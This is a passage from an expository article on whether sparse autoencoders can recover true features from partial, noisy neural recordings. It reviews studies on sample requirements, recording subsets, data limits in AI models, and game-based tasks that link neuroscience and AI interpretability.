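| succeeds | fails | the method needs more or better data |
| succeeds | succeeds | the brain's features are not sparse and linear, or the test was too easy |

The noise is the hardest part to match. In a brain, neurons share much of it, and Lindsay warns that the way researchers add such noise to an artificial network would strongly affect the results. Adding independent noise to each unit would probably make the test too easy, because an autoencoder can mistake shared noise for a feature.

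Researchers would also have to choose carefully how to measure recovery. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which researchers compressed small patches of photographs to half their size by random mixing, then applied sparse coding. The learned dictionary patterns looked random, but correlating their strengths with the original patches revealed the familiar oriented edges. A dictionary from a partial recording may therefore look meaningless even though its latents are active at the right times, so researchers should compare activations with the known features, not just inspect the patterns.

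The same paper calculates how many noise-free samples are enough to guarantee a unique solution. With *m* features, *k* of them active at a time, and suitable directions, this number is

$$N=(k+1)\binom{m}{k} ,$$

where the last term is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *m*. The samples must include *k* + 1 random examples of each combination. With 100 features and two active, 14,850 samples suffice, which is far fewer than the frames in an hour of imaging. With five active, the number is about 450 million. Fewer samples may be enough in practice, but the guarantee is clearly out of reach for most recordings.

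### Partial versions of the experiment

No published study appears to have run the whole experiment with a sparse autoencoder and known features. *Reverse engineering neural networks from many partial recordings* (Arani, Triantafillou and Kording, 2019) is the closest in design. It trained two networks to classify handwritten digits, recorded random subsets of the units in one layer, and trained a second model to predict the network's outputs from those recordings. Recording about 20% of a layer worked almost as well as recording all of it. Noise as strong as Poisson spiking noise had little effect, and recording many small subsets one after another partly made up for recording few units at once.

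These results are encouraging for prediction but provide little evidence about features. Because of the rotation problem, a model can predict the outputs equally well from any invertible mixture of the features. The networks also had to distinguish only ten digits and had at least 128 units in each hidden layer, so much of their activity was probably redundant.

*Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020) tested every combination of nine sampling rates, from all the units down to 0.003% of them, and five noise levels. It aimed to identify the rule that had trained the network, not the network's features, but the same 45 conditions would suit a test of sparse autoencoders.

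In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested the practice of comparing artificial networks with brains by how well the networks predict brain activity. They replaced the brain with a known network, recorded 3,000 of its units per layer without noise, and tried to identify its architecture from six candidates. For several layers, a candidate with the wrong architecture gave the best predictions. In one case, a recurrent network best predicted the activity of a network without recurrent connections. A second measure of similarity identified the right architecture each time, but some wrong ones scored nearly as high. If prediction scores can fail to identify the right network even under these conditions, a slightly higher score for sparse features than for dense ones is weak evidence that the brain uses the sparse features.

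Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced only the amount of training data. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared them with autoencoders trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was often close to the full-data result even with small samples, but the features were not. For BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched one in the full-data dictionary after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million.

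The 29% is less alarming given that Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data can share fewer than half of their latents. But the 2% suggests that very small samples are a problem. If that dictionary had about 16,000 latents, like the one in the paper's main comparison, it was trained on around 300 tokens per latent. An hour of calcium imaging provides fewer than half as many data points per latent for a dictionary of 800 latents. Automatic interpretability scores did not consistently improve with more data, and in several settings were higher with less. Latents from a short brain recording may therefore have convincing labels even if a longer recording would produce different latents.

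Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary trained on a random fraction of the data converges to one trained on all of it as the data grow. These conditions include that the features are identifiable and that training comes close to the best solution. If either fails, longer recordings may not make the dictionaries more similar.

### Direct evidence from AI models

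AI researchers can test sparse autoencoders on complete, noise-free activity, so they do not need to wait for better brain recordings. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that a model's activity is exactly a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. If the inputs include every combination of *K* patterns with enough variety, and the patterns are sufficiently different, no other dictionary can describe the activity with fewer active patterns. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active patterns for some inputs. Researchers can run a model on billions of tokens, which come closer to the required variety than the few hundred stimuli of a typical brain experiment.

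The theory predicts that small dictionaries recover the most common features and that larger ones keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn text into vectors, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. Pairs of autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. PCA components from different kinds of text mostly had no matches, and at most 15% did.

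This is more favourable than Leask and colleagues' results, but partly compatible with them. Peng and colleagues expect small dictionaries to be incomplete. They also predict that when a general feature splits into specific ones as the dictionary grows, the general feature will return in an even larger dictionary. They found examples in hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species.

The result still does not show that the model uses these features. Some latents might persist even in a network with random weights, and running the same test on such networks would show how much of the agreement comes from training. Even without that control, the result is more relevant to AI interpretability than a face pattern in the visual cortex, because it comes from the kind of system that AI researchers want to understand.

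### A common theory

The strongest argument for learning about AI from brains is that the same theory of superposition and sparse coding may apply to both, as Klindt and colleagues propose. They cite evidence that sparse codes from different artificial networks converge on similar concepts. In 2023, they had found that combinations of units were on average easier to interpret than single units, both in image networks and in recordings of neurons responding to pictures.

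If the theory is right, a result about its conditions applies to both fields. For example, if an encoder or training procedure learns in simulations to separate features that usually occur together, it could help with both. Success rates do not transfer in the same way, because they depend on how many features are active at once and how much of the system researchers can record.

Klindt and colleagues do not claim that the theory is complete. The abstract of the journal version mentions open problems where the two fields meet, and we don't yet know whether brains satisfy the theory's assumptions. *Towards a Unified Interpretability of Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* makes a more modest case for cooperation, arguing that each field has developed useful methods that the other hardly knows.

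Brain data can also contribute to AI in a way that does not depend on this theory. Klindt and colleagues mention that Fyshe and colleagues (2014) used brain recordings to refine sparse codes for words. The recordings helped to choose between possible codes rather than to test a method.

### Puzzles, games and play

In both fields, people usually have to label the components that a sparse autoencoder finds, and Ba asks whether these are "really the ground-truth components". He proposes studying animals and AI systems on tasks that are neither completely free nor too tightly controlled, such as puzzles, games and play. These tasks have a mathematical basis and objective rules, and he describes them as conserved by evolution. He expects them to narrow down the algorithms an animal or artificial network could be using.

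Games are useful because their rules determine some of what a good player has to keep track of. Researchers could train a monkey and an artificial network on the same simple board game, then look in both for latents that track each piece's position. If an autoencoder found these latents in the network but not in the monkey, they could degrade the network's activity to match the monkey's recording and repeat the search. If the latents disappeared, the limitations of the recording alone could explain why they weren't found in the monkey.

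The rules of a game do not determine how a player represents it. Two players can choose the same move, one by searching through possible moves and the other by recognising a familiar position. A player can also keep track of a piece without having a separate direction in its neural activity for the piece's position.

The games in the microprocessor study had exact rules, but each game needed many parts of the chip at once, so the lesions revealed little. Jonas and Kording therefore recommend tasks that isolate one kind of computation. A puzzle in which researchers can change one element at a time would be easier to interpret than a full video game.

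Checking for board positions would also test only features that researchers already expect. If an autoencoder finds an unexpected latent in the artificial player, researchers can predict how changing it should affect the next move, then change it and check. The same test would be much harder in the monkey, but a latent that passed it in the artificial player would give researchers a specific prediction to test in the animal.
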